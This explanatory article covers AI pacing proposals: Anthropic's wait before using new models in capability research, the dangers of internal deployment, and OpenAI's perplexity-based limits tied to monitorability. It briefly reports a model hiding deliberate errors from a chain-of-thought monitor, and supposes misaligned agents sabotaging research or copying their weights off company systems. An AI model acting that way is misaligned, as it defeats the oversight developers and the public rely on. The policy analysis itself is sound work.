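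Anthropic probably postponed something, because a false statement to investors could bring legal penalties, as Tech Trenches accepts. But readers can't tell how much the delay cost the company or whether it achieved enough to justify starting in January. An evaluator inside Anthropic could check both, if its access covers training plans.

### Why testing before public release can be too late

Developers often use a model internally before they release it to customers. Suppose a model finishes training on 1 March and staff start using it on 8 March. Testers finish on 19 April, a week before the public launch, and find that the model sometimes exceeds its instructions. The developer can still protect its customers, but the model has already been working on internal systems for six weeks.

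METR distinguishes three dangers that testing before public release does little to address. A thief could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue aims its developer did not intend. The last could happen even during training. A misaligned agent might sabotage research or try to copy its weights to computers outside the company's control.

Some of these risks are also harder to reverse than those of a public launch. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, and stop employees by cutting off their access, but the weights can be stolen for as long as the developer keeps them. METR therefore recommends forecasting a model's abilities before training it, and testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

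A developer can't finish all its tests before anyone inside the company uses the model, because testing is a form of internal use. The developer can start with a small group in an isolated environment and give more people access as results come in. Anthropic's limited deployment of its frontier model worked this way, as do OpenAI's checks on new Astra models before wider internal release.

Written rules are weaker at this stage. Anthropic's scaling policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis of certain internal models, so staff could start using a model before the analysis appears. Calvin also argues that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

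Amodei's proposed law would require developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally. Mathur reports that regulators could block either step if the risk was unacceptable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports required assessments but doubts that they would be very effective, because a company could probably game its risk report. To prevent this, a regulator would need to see the underlying tests and have the technical staff to judge them.

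### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little human guidance. Security and alignment work can start as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use.

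Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his view that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve the next generation. It also reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had suggested a longer delay in August. Under one option in its *How to pace the US frontier*, companies could use for AI research only models trained at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before the developer used it to build its successors, so outsiders would have time to find faults. The rule would also delay a misaligned model's chance to influence the next one.

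The effect of a wait depends on how often a developer trains new models. If it trains one every 120 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capability research about 12% of the time. A 60-day wait keeps it out 50% of the time, and a 90-day wait 75%. With a nine-month wait, researchers would use a model two or three generations behind the newest. Progress would slow by less than these percentages, because staff could keep working with older models.

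If AI helped the developer train a new model every 30 days, the same 14-day wait would take up 47% of the time between models. The rule would therefore become stricter as development sped up, which is when its supporters most want to slow it down. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research could accept the rule because they would expect it to cause little delay.

Fourteen days include ten working days, which is how long METR had to test Claude Opus 5.5. A 60-day wait would allow time for a 20-business-day evaluation and some repairs, and could be just long enough for an eight-week laboratory trial. But the wait restricts only one use of the model. Staff could already be using it for security work, so the wait wouldn't protect against theft or against misbehaviour during that work.

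The exemption for safety research is also hard to police. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability, since a better way to supervise a model may also make it more useful. Auditors would have to examine what the model was doing and decide whether it counted as safety research. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic has not said who, if anyone, will check the 14 days.

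Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity before Amodei's essay appeared, objects to rules that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a danger. It accepts that humans must keep practical control over how companies develop AI, but points out that researchers have long used AI to improve AI and warns that broad restrictions could harm US economic growth and national security. This is a good argument for defining the restricted work narrowly, but a weaker one against a short wait that gives people time to examine a new model before relying on it.

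Anthropic had a particular reason to act in November. It disclosed in an amended stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". WPXI reports that he would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Someone would first have to choose what to measure.

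### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text it has not seen in training. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers record the probability it assigned to the token that came next.

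Perplexity = exp(-(1/N) Σ log p)

Here N is the number of tokens, p is the model's probability for each correct token, and log is the natural logarithm. The part inside the outer brackets is the average loss. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains that this average is the log-perplexity, the figure OpenAI tracks.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average loss is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. An average loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.39, and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.69. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

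OpenAI published its scores from GPT-3.5 onwards and linked some of them to new abilities:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematics problems |
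| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities that OpenAI expects but can't name |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce advances in pretraining too quickly for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

On 30 November, OpenAI added that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, which is how well people can observe and understand what a model is doing. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. A successor might be necessary because GPT-6 Astra hid deliberate errors from such a monitor.

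Under this proposal, a perplexity score would help decide when a model needs closer scrutiny, and monitorability would be judged first. That judgement would depend on the model and its monitoring system together, so a developer could pass by improving the monitor, making the model's reasoning easier to follow, or both.

### What one general measure gains

Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, so a shared limit could take effect before internal deployment. Many tests of behaviour, by contrast, work only after the model has learned to follow instructions.

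A general measure also doesn't depend on a complete list of dangers. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. A limit on perplexity might make developers pause before a model gains an ability that no existing test covers. The measure also stays useful longer than a benchmark that models soon master.

Perplexity reflects better training methods as well as the amount of compute used. For that reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considered it a much better measure for pacing than compute alone, though not necessarily the right one.

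### What it misses

The biggest gap is that the score of the base model, the version that exists before later training, misses improvements made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, can greatly improve a model's answers without changing that score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have very similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score might have caught GPT-4.5, a larger model, and missed the more useful GPT-5.2.

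A developer near a limit could exploit this by putting more effort into later training, giving the model better tools, or letting it work unattended for longer. These changes would not affect the base model's score, but they might make the finished system much more dangerous.

The measure also doesn't cover behaviour. OpenAI's chart includes a later model, GPT-6.2, which scores much better than GPT-5.2, but outsiders can't tell from that improvement whether OpenAI fixed the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have identical scores despite their different safeguards.

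The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained mainly on biology might predict this code badly but still be able to help someone make a virus. As with other tests, leaked test text could inflate a model's score. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of unseen text is small.

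Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte text equally well. The first divides it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and the second into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.5. Both have a total loss of 500, but their perplexities are 7.39 and 12.18.

Developers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens. After conversion from natural logarithms to bits, both models score 500 ÷ (1,000 × 0.693), or about 0.72 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested this measure for comparisons between companies. The companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

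Setting the thresholds would be difficult even with identical tests. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows its minimum. A drop from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.60, but only a fifth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the minimum, so equally spaced thresholds could become dangerously far apart.

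### How competitors and critics responded

Microsoft was the first competitor to supply a comparable figure. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the GPT-5.6 Sol base model. The two figures can be compared directly because both companies use the same tokeniser. Suleyman called Microsoft's access a special case.

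Researchers at Google DeepMind cautioned that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model can predict common phrases well and still give a wrong answer. This limitation matters less if the score is only used to trigger a closer examination than if it is used to decide whether a model is safe.

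Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit, and urged other companies to publish their figures. thezvi made the same appeal to Anthropic, which prefers tests of capability. He complained that the company had not named a specific alternative. He also thought securities rules might prevent Anthropic from publishing its scores before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market debut was due to end.

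Scores can be useful at first even if they aren't comparable between companies, because a sharp fall from one company's model to its next would still be a warning. A shared limit would require much more agreement. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki also didn't set a first limit or a date. OpenAI could therefore publish a better score with each new model without ever reaching a point where it had agreed to stop.
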